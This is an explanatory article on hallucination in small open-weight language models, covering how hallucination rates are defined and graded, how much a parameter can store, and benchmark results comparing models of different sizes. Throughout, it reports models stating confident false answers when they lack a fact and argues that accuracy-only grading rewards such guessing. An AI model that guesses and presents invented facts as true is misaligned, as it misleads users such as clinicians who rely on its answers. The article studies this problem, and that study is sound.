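# Hallucination in small open-weight language models, and what chain-of-thought prompting and grounding achieve against it

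## What hallucination means and how its rate is counted

A hallucination is output that a language model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by the source text the model was given. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write these statements as fluently as true ones, so a reader who does not already know the answer has little way to tell them apart. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe asking DeepSeek-V3, a model far too large for a laptop, for Kalai's birthday and telling it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

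In that case, the model lacked the fact and answered anyway. How many facts a model has learned and how it responds when it lacks one are separate properties. A developer can improve one without changing the other, and a single "hallucination rate" often mixes them.

### Small models and how they produce text

A language model is a very large mathematical function. Its parameters are the numbers inside that function, and training adjusts them over an enormous body of text until the model predicts the next token well. A token is a short word or a fragment of a longer one. To answer a question, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The software around it picks one of the likelier tokens, appends it to the text and runs the function again for the next token. Unless someone has attached a search tool or supplied documents, the answer has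 to come from whatever the parameters retain. Researchers call a question asked without such help a closed-book question.

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its parameters, also called weights, so that anyone can download and run it. Other developers keep their parameters private and sell access over the internet. People often loosely call open-weight models open-source, though the developer may not have released the training data or code.

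A model's size determines where it can run. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 gigabytes of memory. Compressing it to half a byte per parameter reduces that to about 4 gigabytes, which fits in an ordinary laptop's memory. "Small" has no agreed limit, but a ceiling of about 30 billion parameters includes most models people run on a single machine. A hospital may choose such a model so that patient records never leave its own server. Running the model locally also avoids per-question fees and works without a network connection.

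Small models have also become good at many tasks. Willison (2026) pointed out in August that Qwen 3.8 27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, scored 52 on an index of AI ability, one point behind an open-weight model with 753 billion. The index averages many kinds of work, including coding, so the close scores are not evidence that the smaller model stores as many facts.

### False statements, unfaithful statements and reasoning errors

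The definition of hallucination has two parts that require different checks. A checker must compare a statement with the world to find out whether it is false, but need only read a supplied text to find out whether that text supports the statement. Faithfulness is agreement with the supplied text, regardless of whether that text is true. The review *Hallucination to Truth* (2025) also distinguishes faithfulness from factuality.

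*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) shows that an answer can be factually correct but unfaithful to its source. Suppose a document states that the 2024 Summer Olympics took place in Cape Town, and a user asks where the document says they were held. If a model answers "Paris", it gives the real location but contradicts the document. The same error occurs when a model summarises a patient's chart and replaces an unusual recorded dose with the usual one.

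Bang and colleagues define hallucination more narrowly, as output inconsistent with the model's input or its training data, so a factual error is not always a hallucination. If a model whose training data ended in September 2023 names Tokyo as the latest Summer Games, they do not count the answer as a hallucination, because it matches what the model learned. The distinction is useful to developers, because outdated knowledge and invention need different fixes. But it is hard to apply, because few people can search a model's training data. Bang and colleagues themselves have to assume that the data included Wikipedia. An outdated answer also still misinforms the user, which is a good reason to count any false statement presented as fact as a hallucination.

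The older words "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" hallucination cause some confusion here. Intrinsic hallucinations contradict the input. Extrinsic ones, depending on the paper, conflict with the training data, conflict with the world, or merely go beyond anything the input can confirm. As *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) observes, the definition has shifted over time, and the one a benchmark adopts shapes what it measures. (A benchmark is a fixed test that researchers give to many models.)

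Reasoning errors are a different kind of failure. A model may correctly recall a dose of 5 milligrams per kilogram and correctly read a weight of 20 kilograms, then multiply them wrongly and write 120 milligrams. More documents would not fix this, but many studies count such errors as hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues, for example, list "2" and "3" as hallucinated answers to the question of how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, though counting letters requires no outside fact. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) reports hallucinations in 31.4% of 800 question-and-answer pairs from real conversations. The rates were highest for two topics, mathematics and number problems and questions about dates and calendars, at 60% each, and the study links the date errors to weak reasoning about time. The 31.4% therefore includes some calculation errors as well as missing knowledge.

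### Abstention, calibration and the usual remedies

A model that lacks a fact can abstain, meaning that it declines to answer or says it does not know. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% of the questions correctly and o4-mini 24%. But gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% and o4-mini on only 1%, which accounts for almost all of the gap between their error rates of 26% and 75%.

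To abstain well, a model needs some internal signal of doubt. Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested it in two ways in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, the paper that introduced SimpleQA. They asked models to state their confidence as a percentage; a perfectly calibrated model would be right on 75% of the answers it gave with 75% confidence. They also asked each question 100 times and compared the frequency of the most common answer with how often that answer was correct. A model that knows little can still be well calibrated. For example, a model that gets one question in ten right and always reports 10% confidence is perfectly calibrated.

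Chain-of-thought prompting means asking a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. A reasoning model is trained to produce long intermediate reasoning without being asked. Developers make many small reasoning models by distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. Grounding means giving the model source text and requiring it to base its answer on that text. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a form of grounding in which a search step picks the text for each question.

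### Three rates that share a name

A model asked a closed-book question with a single correct answer can answer correctly, answer incorrectly or decline. The numbers of these outcomes are *r*, *w* and *d* respectively. Three different fractions of these counts are called the "hallucination rate" in the literature.

An example with two invented models, each asked the same 100 questions, illustrates how much the choice matters. Model A gets 10 right and 20 wrong and declines 70. Model B gets 60 right and 36 wrong and declines 4.

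| Rate | Formula | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error share of all questions | w / (r + w + d) | 20/100 = 20% | 36/100 = 36% |
| Guess rate when ignorant | w / (w + d) | 20/90 = 22% | 36/40 = 90% |
| Error share of answers given | w / (r + w) | 20/30 = 67% | 36/96 = 37.5% |

Model A hallucinates less than model B by the error share of all questions and far less by the guess rate when ignorant, but nearly twice as much by the error share of answers given. All three figures are correct, but they have different uses. The error share of all questions measures how many false statements a hospital's staff will meet per hundred queries. A doctor deciding how far to trust an answer already on the screen needs the error share of answers given, which is two in three for model A. The guess rate when ignorant comes closest to isolating behaviour from knowledge, but it covers only the questions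 a model failed to get right. There are 90 of these for model A and 40 for model B, and the 40 are not necessarily among the 90. A model that never declines to answer scores 100% on this measure, however much it knows.

Published work uses all three rates. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which accompanied two open-weight models, reports wrong answers as a share of all questions. Bang and colleagues divide wrong answers by the number of answers given. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, reports the guess rate when ignorant but adds partly correct answers to the denominator.

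The ranking of real models can also flip depending on which rate is used. Bang and colleagues put 5,000 short questions drawn from Wikipedia to 13 models. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, declined 83% of them, while OpenAI's much more knowledgeable GPT-4o declined 4%. Of the answers each model gave, 48% of Llama's and 45% of GPT-4o's were wrong. Recalculated from the same results, the error share of all questions is about 8% for Llama and 43% for GPT-4o, and the guess rate when ignorant is about 9% for Llama and 91% for GPT-4o.

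Test conditions also affect the measured rates. Bang and colleagues assume that the models' training data covers their questions, so they count declining to answer as a fault, which they call "false refusal". Jackson and colleagues tell each model beforehand that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. The guess rate they measure may therefore be lower than the rate when an ordinary user gives no such instruction.

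### Scoring right, wrong and declined answers together

AA-Omniscience also combines knowledge and behaviour in a single score. A right answer counts as +1, a wrong one as −1, and an abstention or partly correct answer as 0. The total is divided by the number of questions and multiplied by 100, giving a score from −100 to 100. Model A would score −10 and model B +24. Model B scores higher because it knows much more, even though it guesses nine times in ten when it does not know the answer.

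Jackson and colleagues concede that a model declining every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested. It would also score higher than model A, which gets ten answers right.

The rule is one case of a scheme that Wei and colleagues had proposed, in which a model loses *p* points for each wrong answer and the tester chooses *p*. With *p* set at 9, a model finishes above zero only if at least nine in ten of its attempted answers are right. The choice of *p* can reverse a ranking. Models A and B tie when *p* is a little over 3, with B ahead at lower values and A ahead at higher ones. Setting *p* at 1 assumes that a wrong answer does exactly as much harm as a right one does good, which may be more reasonable for a quiz than for a drug chart.

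Artificial Analysis revised the benchmark in October 2026. According to its *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the combined figure is now called the "Net Score", and most models score lower because the company removed questions that had become too easy, although the models themselves have not got worse. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives the new total as 3,000 questions, down from 6,000 at launch. The company's overall ranking of models now includes accuracy, which measures knowledge, and the guess rate, which measures behaviour, as separate components. Scores from before and after the revision are not comparable.

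### Who marks the answers

All these rates depend on telling right answers from wrong ones. For short questions, this is usually done with an answer key, and answer keys contain mistakes. Wei and colleagues kept a SimpleQA question only if two people independently gave the same answer. They then gave a random 1,000 of the questions to a third person and found real faults in 2.8% of them, such as ambiguous wording or reputable sources that disagree. For example, two well-known websites give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve.

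Even a few per cent of faulty questions can matter, because they collect among the "hard" ones. When the answer key is wrong, a model that gives the true answer is marked wrong. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cleaned up the SimpleQA benchmark. After a selection that favoured questions leading models had failed, they had 1,218 questions, and they removed 145 of them, about 12%, because the sources conflicted or the question was ambiguous. They also replaced exact numerical answers with acceptable ranges, which raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5 to 58.4 without changing any question.

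Longer texts, such as a summary of a patient's record, have no one-line answer key, so people have to read them. To check faithfulness, annotators can mark the exact words that the source does not support, as they did for RAGTruth, a collection of answers written from retrieved documents. Clinicians need to read medical content, and their time is expensive, so samples tend to be small. Human readers also make mistakes: in the SimpleQA check, the third person gave seven incomplete answers in 1,000 and contradicted their own cited source in six.

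Because human grading is expensive, most large benchmarks now use another language model to grade each answer, given the question and the answer key. Bang and colleagues found that their grader agreed with human judgement 96.7% of the time on whether a model had abstained and 95.6% of the time on whether an answer was correct. Haas and colleagues looked for hard cases by having a model grade the same answers ten times. The grades varied most when an answer added extra information, gave a number close to the correct one, or hedged.

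How a hedged answer is counted depends partly on the benchmark's grading rules. Under SimpleQA's rules, a reply is wrong if it names the right footballer but adds that another may have scored too. Under AA-Omniscience's instructions, an admission of ignorance followed by two possible names counts as not attempted. A model that hedges often could therefore have a high error rate on SimpleQA and a low one on AA-Omniscience without changing its behaviour.

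Grading errors matter little when comparing models with hallucination rates of 26% and 75%, but they matter a great deal when rates are near zero. If a model answers 2% of questions wrong and the rest correctly, and the grader mistakenly marks 4% of the correct answers wrong, the measured error rate is about 6%, and two-thirds of the reported hallucinations are correct answers that the grader mismarked.

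## Why smaller models know less and why they guess anyway

Small models state false things for two reasons. They have too few parameters to store all the facts in the training text, and when a fact is missing, they tend to answer anyway. This tendency comes mostly from how developers train and grade models, and large models show it too.

### How much a parameter can store

Researchers measure stored knowledge in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A birth date picked at random from 67,200 possible dates carries about 16 bits, because identifying it takes about 16 such questions.

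Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many bits of fact a model can store by training models on invented people. Each person had a random birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer, together about 47 bits. Because the details were random, a model could not infer them from patterns and had to store them. The researchers wrote the details as ordinary English sentences, trained models of many sizes from scratch on up to 20 million people, and used each model's accuracy to calculate the minimum it must have stored. This was about 2 bits per parameter across different model shapes and kinds of data. The models could also use these facts to answer questions, so they had done more than memorise sentences.

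That figure holds when each fact appears about 1,000 times in training, but it falls to about 1 bit per parameter with 100 appearances. Compressing each parameter to 8 bits did not reduce capacity, but compressing it to 4 bits, the format common on laptops, cut capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li tried only one compression method, and a model that was not at capacity before compression might lose less.

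Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, found a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained models on strings of 64 random tokens, each containing 704 bits of information. The better a model has memorised a string, the higher the probability it assigns to it, and the fewer bits are needed to encode the string using the model. They counted the bits saved as the amount stored. With more strings, the total rose and then levelled off at the model's capacity.

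The 3.6 bits measure raw storage of meaningless strings, while the 2 bits measure facts that a model can produce when asked. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) treats the higher figure as a refinement of the lower one, but the lower one is more relevant to hallucination, since a user gains nothing from a fact that the model cannot produce. The result also depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the approach of Morris and colleagues with random labels and found only about 0.8 bits per parameter.

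The table applies the main figures to a model with 1 billion parameters and one with 70 billion.

| Storage per parameter | 1 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 bits (random strings) | 3.6 billion bits (450 MB) | 252 billion bits (31.5 GB) |
| 2 bits (facts seen 1,000 times) | 2 billion bits (250 MB) | 140 billion bits (17.5 GB) |
| 1 bit (facts seen 100 times) | 1 billion bits (125 MB) | 70 billion bits (8.75 GB) |
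| 0.7 bits (after 4-bit compression) | 0.7 billion bits (88 MB) | 49 billion bits (6.1 GB) |

At 2 bits per parameter, the smaller model could store about 43 million of the invented people and the larger one about 3 billion. Both columns assume that capacity keeps growing in proportion to size, well beyond the range of the experiments. Morris and colleagues measured capacity in models of 100,000 to 20 million parameters, so a 70-billion-parameter model is at least 3,500 times larger than any of them. Allen-Zhu and Li's largest set of people contains only about 1 billion bits.

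How much of the world's knowledge would fit in a model is uncertain. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold more than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined, but this rests on their belief that those 20.5 billion words contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge. Lu and colleagues, cited in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, are much less optimistic. They estimate that memorising every fact in the public database Wikidata would take about 1,000 billion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

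Real models also train on far more than reference works. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store one bit for roughly every 500 tokens of training text, so it can't retain most of the detail in that text.

### Why rare facts are the first to go

Training lowers a model's average prediction error over the whole training text. If one fact appears a thousand times as often as another, knowing it lowers that average a thousand times as much but takes up no more of the model's capacity. A model with limited capacity therefore lowers its error most by storing common facts and dropping rare ones.

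*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) compares training a model with limited capacity to packing a knapsack with the most valuable items that fit. Facts compete for space with each other and with everything else that helps to predict text, such as grammar and common phrases. Each extra bit of capacity used for general web text brings a smaller improvement than the last, so as a model grows, storing rarer facts eventually becomes worthwhile. In this analysis, the lowest frequency at which a model learns a fact is proportional to 1/*M*^(α+1), where *M* is the model's capacity and α describes how quickly its error on general text falls with size.

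They estimated α at 0.283, which predicts an exponent of 1.283, but measured an exponent of 1.152 in models they trained on a mixture of web text and invented biographies. If the measured exponent held up to 70 billion parameters, a model of that size could learn facts about 130 times rarer than a 1-billion-parameter model could.

Whether a model learns a fact depends on the fact's share of the training text, and repetition alone does not make up for a low share. Gu and colleagues trained a model with 70 million parameters on text that was one-fifth biographies. The model could recall almost none of them, even after each had appeared about 3,000 times. Allen-Zhu and Li had needed only 1,000 appearances when no other text competed for the model's capacity. In another experiment, a model with 410 million parameters also learned almost nothing from 1.28 million biographies. When the researchers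 removed nearly half of the biographies and repeated the rest more often, its accuracy rose to about 40%.

Allen-Zhu and Li had already found a similar effect. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk, a model's capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20 if each fact appeared 100 times, but only by a factor of 1.3 if each appeared 1,000 times. The 20-fold loss shrank to twofold when every useful passage began with a marker, similar to a reliable website's name. Choosing and labelling training data well can therefore offset some of a small model's disadvantage.

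Evidence from released models is less direct, because nobody outside the companies that trained them can count how often a fact appeared in the training data. Gu and colleagues used the monthly views of Wikipedia pages as a stand-in. For three families of open-weight models (Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2), they found the popularity level above which each model answered at least 60% of questions correctly. This threshold generally fell as models grew, though the rate varied by family.

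If models train on similar text for long enough to fill their capacity, a small model should nearly match a large one on common facts and fall far behind on rare ones. Comparing small and large models on the same questions can test this prediction. In a hospital, for example, a small model would be fairly reliable on the usual dose of a common painkiller but not on an interaction between two rarely prescribed drugs. Limited capacity explains only why the model lacks a fact, not why it makes one up.

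### How a missing fact becomes a false statement

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns only to predict text. A date almost always follows the words "Adam Kalai was born on". A model that has not stored the right date has still learned that a date comes next, so it spreads its probability over many dates and the software picks one. Kalai and colleagues turned this intuition into a proof that does not depend on the model's internal design or on its predicting one token at a time.

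Their central idea is that producing valid statements is at least as hard as recognising them. Suppose that every plausible statement on some topic is either valid or an error, with |*V*| valid statements and |*E*| errors, and that the training text contains no errors. Now set up a test in which half the items come from the training text and half are errors picked at random. The model can act as the judge: a statement passes if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, and otherwise fails. If the model misjudges a share *m* of the test items, then the share of errors in the text it generates satisfies

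error rate ≥ 2*m* − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

where δ measures how poorly calibrated the model is at that cut-off.

The factor of 2 comes from the two possible mistakes. If the model passes a false statement, it gives that statement a probability above 1/|*E*|. The statement's weight in the test is only 1/(2|*E*|), so the model generates it more than twice as often as it counts in the test. The other mistake is to fail a true statement. Suppose the true statements that fail make up 30% of the training text, and therefore 15% of the test. A well-calibrated model also places about 30% of its own probability below the cut-off. True statements can account for only a little of that, because each gets at most 1/|*E*| and there are few of them compared with the errors. The rest, close to 30%, must fall on errors.

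A question about a person's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so |*V*|/|*E*| is about 0.5%. A well-calibrated model that misjudges 20% of the test items will therefore err at least 39.5% of the time. Pretraining keeps δ small because, if a model put too much or too little probability above the cut-off, just rescaling its probabilities would improve its predictions.

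The same reasoning gives a more concrete result for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This bound comes from a statistical estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species seen only once, the chance that the next sighting will be a new species is about 20%. In the same way, the number of birthdays that appear once indicates how many never appear, and a model cannot work out those missing birthdays by reasoning.

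The full version subtracts some corrections from the share *s* of facts seen once. With at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

where *N* is the number of training examples and |*E*| is the number of wrong answers to each question. With 100 million examples and *s* at 20%, the guaranteed minimum for a perfectly calibrated model is about 18%. With 1 million examples, it is below 8%, so the result is informative only for large collections of facts. Kalai and colleagues also show that a suitable learning method can keep errors close to *s*, which means the bound cannot be raised much.

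Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved an earlier version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). It did not cover models that respond to questions or that can say "I don't know". *Innovation* (2026) points out that the earlier framework also has no notion of truth based on meaning. A statement counts as a fact if the source of the training documents could have produced it, so a model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating if it stated something true that Wikipedia leaves out. The newer proof avoids this by separating valid statements from errors at the start, but it has to assume that the training text is free of errors. Kalai and colleagues expect real text, which contains errors, to raise the rate.

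The bound based on facts seen once does not depend on the number of parameters. A model with 1 billion parameters and one with 70 billion face the same minimum if they train on the same text and are equally well calibrated. Size matters for facts that the text repeats but the model fails to retain. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version of the work published in *Nature*, discusses references to books and articles. Models are notorious for inventing references, even though a real one usually appears in many places. The paper suggests that a neural network may be a poor way to represent a list of references, and less reliable than a database.

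Kalai and colleagues capture this with a related bound, which replaces the actual model with the best judge that any model of its type could be. Their example is an old kind of language model that used only the previous two words. After both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", those two words are "out of", so the model has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind" and is wrong at least half the time. They do not apply this bound to parameter counts, but the reasoning extends easily to storage. If a small model cannot hold as many facts, even the best possible small model will misjudge more statements, which raises the minimum error rate.

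None of this makes hallucination unavoidable in a finished chatbot. The proofs apply to well-calibrated models straight out of pretraining, and later training can change calibration. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple system that would never hallucinate because it looks up answers to a fixed set of questions in a database, uses a calculator for sums and replies "I don't know" to everything else.

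### Grading that gives nothing for "I don't know"

After pretraining, developers train a model further to make it a useful assistant. This stage could teach it to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks encourage guessing. Of the ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, and under its instructions an unhelpful admission of ignorance could score 3 or 4, while a fair answer containing hallucinations scores 5 or 6.

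Developers of open-weight models have faced the same incentive. The Open LLM Leaderboard was a standard public ranking of these models until its updates stopped in 2025. Kalai and colleagues found that all six tests it averaged generally gave no credit for abstaining.

The effect on scores is simple to work out. Suppose a model's chance of being right on a question is *q*. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *L* points. The average score from answering is

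*q* × 1 − (1 − *q*) × *L*

Answering is better than abstaining when this is above zero, that is, when *q* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). If wrong answers carry no penalty, guessing is better than abstaining whenever there is any chance of being right, even the 1 in 365 chance of guessing a birthday correctly.

A tester can also choose a confidence level *t* and set the penalty so that answering is worthwhile only when the chance *q* of being right exceeds *t*. The required penalty is *L* = *t*/(1 − *t*), which makes the average score from answering *q* − (1 − *q*)*t*/(1 − *t*). Multiplying by 1 − *t*, which is positive, gives *q*(1 − *t*) − (1 − *q*)*t* = *q* − *t*, so the score is above zero exactly when *q* is greater than *t*.

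A threshold of 50% therefore needs a penalty of 1 point, 75% needs 3 points and 90% needs 9. (The 2025 preprint lists 2 points for 75%, but its formula gives 3, which the *Nature* version lists.) AA-Omniscience takes off 1 point for each wrong answer, so it rewards answering whenever a model is more likely right than wrong.

Grading by accuracy alone may give developers of small models the strongest incentive to let them guess. If guesses are right 5% of the time, guessing adds 4.5 points to the accuracy of a model that lacks the answers to 90 questions out of 100, but only 2 points to that of a model that lacks 40. With a penalty of 1 point per error, the same guesses would lower the two models' scores by 81 and 36 points. This assumes that both models guess equally well, and a small model's guesses may be worse.

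Kalai and colleagues tested the incentive on four leading models, using SimpleQA and a simple safeguard in which a model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. The safeguard reduced errors in all four models, but it also reduced accuracy. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the change. With 1 point deducted for each error, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.28.

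A further experiment included the scoring rule in the question. Under ordinary conditions, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of questions correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and abstained on the rest. When the instructions told it to make its best guess, it got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. The instruction raised its rate of guessing when it lacked the answer from about 25% to 98%, with no change to its parameters.

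However, stating the rule did not always make models careful enough. When the instructions described stakes equivalent to losing 3 or 9 points per error, all four leading models still answered so often that, without the safeguard, they scored below zero, which was worse than if they had declined every question.

The derivation shows what a model that maximises its score should do, but not how far benchmarks have shaped the models people use. Their influence depends on whether developers choose training methods and finished models by accuracy, and whether the resulting behaviour carries over to ordinary conversations. The experiment supports part of this by showing that accuracy scores can count against a useful safeguard. It does not measure how many hallucinations come from the grading, and it included no small open-weight models.

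### Fine-tuning on unknown facts and copying larger models

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller, selected set of examples. Many organisations do this to teach an open-weight model about their own field. Gekhman and colleagues examined one risk of this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). According to Kalai and colleagues' summary, fine-tuning on new information can lower the hallucination rate at first, but the rate later rises.

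A likely explanation is that the examples teach the model to guess as well as teaching it facts. Suppose a model has not stored where someone was born, and a fine-tuning example gives the town as the correct response. The model may learn the town, but it also practices naming a town when it has none stored. A smaller model lacks more of the facts in any given set of examples, so the effect should be stronger in small models unless the trainer first removes the examples whose facts the model does not know.

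By 2026 researchers were treating the effect as established, as the title of *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) shows. That paper's analysis includes a "forgetting law", and adding knowledge late in training is known to cause forgetting. When Gu and colleagues continued training a 410-million-parameter model on a mixture that was one-fifth Wikipedia biographies, it got worse at predicting other text. They stopped after 20 billion of the planned 32 billion tokens, and the model had still learned few of the biographies.

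Copying a larger model can produce a similar mismatch. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) examined open models fine-tuned on the outputs of proprietary ones. The copies improved in style and in following instructions but fell short on factual accuracy, coding and problem-solving, and hired human raters had trouble noticing the difference. Someone who judges answers by their tone could be worse off with such a copy than with a clumsier model with equally little knowledge.

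The finding about coding and problem-solving is out of date, since developers now use distillation to make small reasoning models that do both well. The finding about facts is still consistent with later work on how models store them. A small model can learn a fact from a larger model's answers only if it has the capacity to store it and the fact appears often enough in the training data. It learns to sound confident much more easily. A large model gives direct answers to questions it can answer, and a small model trained on those answers learns to respond the same way whether or not it has stored the facts.

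Better examples would not entirely solve this. Kalai and colleagues prove that a well-calibrated model makes errors even when it is trained on dialogues that contain no errors and many admissions of ignorance. The larger model also says "I don't know" where its own knowledge has gaps, and the smaller model has many more gaps.

### When knowing less makes abstaining easier

A small model does not have to guess more often than a large one when it lacks a fact. Kalai and colleagues argue that it can be easier for a small model to recognise its limits. For example, when asked a question in Māori, a model that knows no Māori can simply say that it does not know, while a model that knows some has to work out how confident to be. They add that being well calibrated takes much less computation than being accurate.

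This is compatible with their proof that well-calibrated models make errors, because calibration is a property of a model's probabilities, while abstaining requires the model to act on them. A model that gives each of 365 dates the same probability is perfectly calibrated about a birthday it has not learned, but it will still produce a date if it was trained only to continue text. Further training could teach it to abstain when no answer is likely enough, without requiring it to store more facts. Some developers train small models this way.

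The Māori example is an easy case because the model lacks the whole subject, and the language of the question shows this. Rare facts are harder because they are scattered among common ones and the questions look alike. A small model may have stored the usual dose of one drug but not that of another, and the two questions differ only in the drug's name. To abstain on the right one, the model needs a signal of how uncertain it is about that particular fact, as does the model that has learned some Māori.

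A small model might therefore learn to decline often without learning which questions to decline. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, declined most questions in the *HalluLens* test and still got nearly half of its answers wrong.

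## Tests that compare small and large models on the same questions

A fair test of the effect of model size puts the same questions to two models that differ in little besides size. Such pairs are rare, because developers usually change the training data and methods along with the size. The closest pair is gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two open-weight models that OpenAI released together in August 2025 and trained with the same methods. For each token, the smaller model uses 3.6 billion of its 20.9 billion parameters, and the larger uses 5.1 billion of its 116.8 billion.

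The larger model therefore has 5.6 times as much room for facts but does only about 1.4 times as much computation per token. The two models are not perfectly matched, because training the larger one took almost ten times as much computing time.

### Knowledge and guessing in the gpt-oss pair

The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* gives results for SimpleQA and for PersonQA, a set of questions on publicly known facts about people. Neither model could search the internet.

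| Benchmark and model | Right | Wrong | Remainder | Guess rate when ignorant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, 20b | 6.7% | 91.4% | 1.9% | 98% |
| SimpleQA, 120b | 16.8% | 78.2% | 5.0% | 94% |
| PersonQA, 20b | 15.5% | 53.2% | 31.3% | 63% |
| PersonQA, 120b | 29.8% | 49.1% | 21.1% | 70% |

The card reports only the shares of right and wrong answers. The guess rates rest on the assumption that the remaining responses are all abstentions, which the card does not state. OpenAI's figures for another of its models, o4-mini, support this assumption for SimpleQA. The card's figures leave a remainder of 1.6%, and OpenAI separately reported that the model abstained on 1% of the questions. On PersonQA, the remainder could include some unfinished answers, which would change the guess rates.

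A model's error share of all questions equals the share it fails to answer correctly multiplied by its guess rate, which is how often it gives a wrong answer to those questions instead of declining to answer. On PersonQA, the 20b model failed to answer 84.5% of questions correctly. If it had guessed as often as the 120b model, it would have been wrong on 59% of all questions, ten points more than the larger model. It guessed less often, so it was wrong on 53%. The smaller model therefore made more errors because it could answer fewer questions correctly, and its lower guess rate narrowed the gap to about four points.

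On SimpleQA, the smaller model guessed slightly more than the larger one, but the extra guessing accounts for less than 4 points of the 13-point gap in errors. Missing knowledge accounts for the rest, between 9 and 10 points.

The two models' guess rates are not strictly comparable because the models fail different sets of questions. The rates also depend heavily on the benchmark. The 20b model's guess rate is 35 points higher on SimpleQA than on PersonQA, while the two models differ by at most about 7 points on the same benchmark.

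### Identifying a subject and recalling its details

Knowing roughly who someone is takes less stored information than knowing where they were born. In *KGHaluBench*, Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested these two kinds of knowledge separately in 25 models. They drew random subjects from Wikidata and asked each model for an overview of about 200 words that included three specific details. For the actor Robin Williams, for example, the details were his occupation, place of birth and children.

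Their software first checked whether the model had abstained. It then compared the answer's meaning and wording with a reference description of the subject, and if the two were too different, it recorded that the model had failed to identify the subject. The software checked the three details only if the answer passed.

Among the answers given, failures to identify the subject fell from 54.75% in models with 8 to 32 billion parameters to 11.91% in large proprietary models. Errors of detail fell by only 24.6 points, from about 52% to 27%. About 40% of the stronger models' answers still contained exactly one wrong detail. Such an error may be harder to catch than an answer about the wrong person, since the rest of the answer is correct.

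The detail figures probably understate the effect of size, because the software checked details only for subjects that a model had identified, and for a small model these are likely to be the better-known ones. The rate of wrong details includes details that the answer left out as well as false statements. The software agreed with human judgement 79% of the time on identifying the subject and 88% on details. The large gap between the groups is therefore more reliable than the exact percentages.

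Small open-weight models differ from large proprietary ones in training as well as size. But larger models also made fewer errors within the Llama 3.1 family. Failures to identify the subject fell from 44% with 8 billion parameters to 11% with 405 billion, and errors of detail fell from 52% to 27%. Training still matters among models of similar size. Qwen2.5-72B failed to identify the subject in 55% of its answers, twice the rate of Llama-3.3-70B.

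Robertson and colleagues also tested the gpt-oss pair, and the percentages here are recalculated from their results. The 20b model identified the subject in about 22% of all questions and the 120b model in 47%. When they did not identify it, they gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining at nearly the same rate, 28% for the 20b model and 26% for the 120b model.

Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, which are nearly equal in size, show the reverse. Both identified the subject in 38.8% of questions, so their breadth of knowledge was about the same. But Gemma described the wrong thing in 58.7% of questions, almost twice Llama's 30.0%, because Gemma abstained on only 2.5% of questions and Llama on 31.2%.

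### Questions about things that do not exist

Guess rates are easier to compare if no model can know the answer. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) asked every model the same questions about invented terms and names. The only acceptable response was to abstain, which included saying that the thing does not exist. Their hallucination rate is the share of responses that did not abstain, so it is a guess rate.

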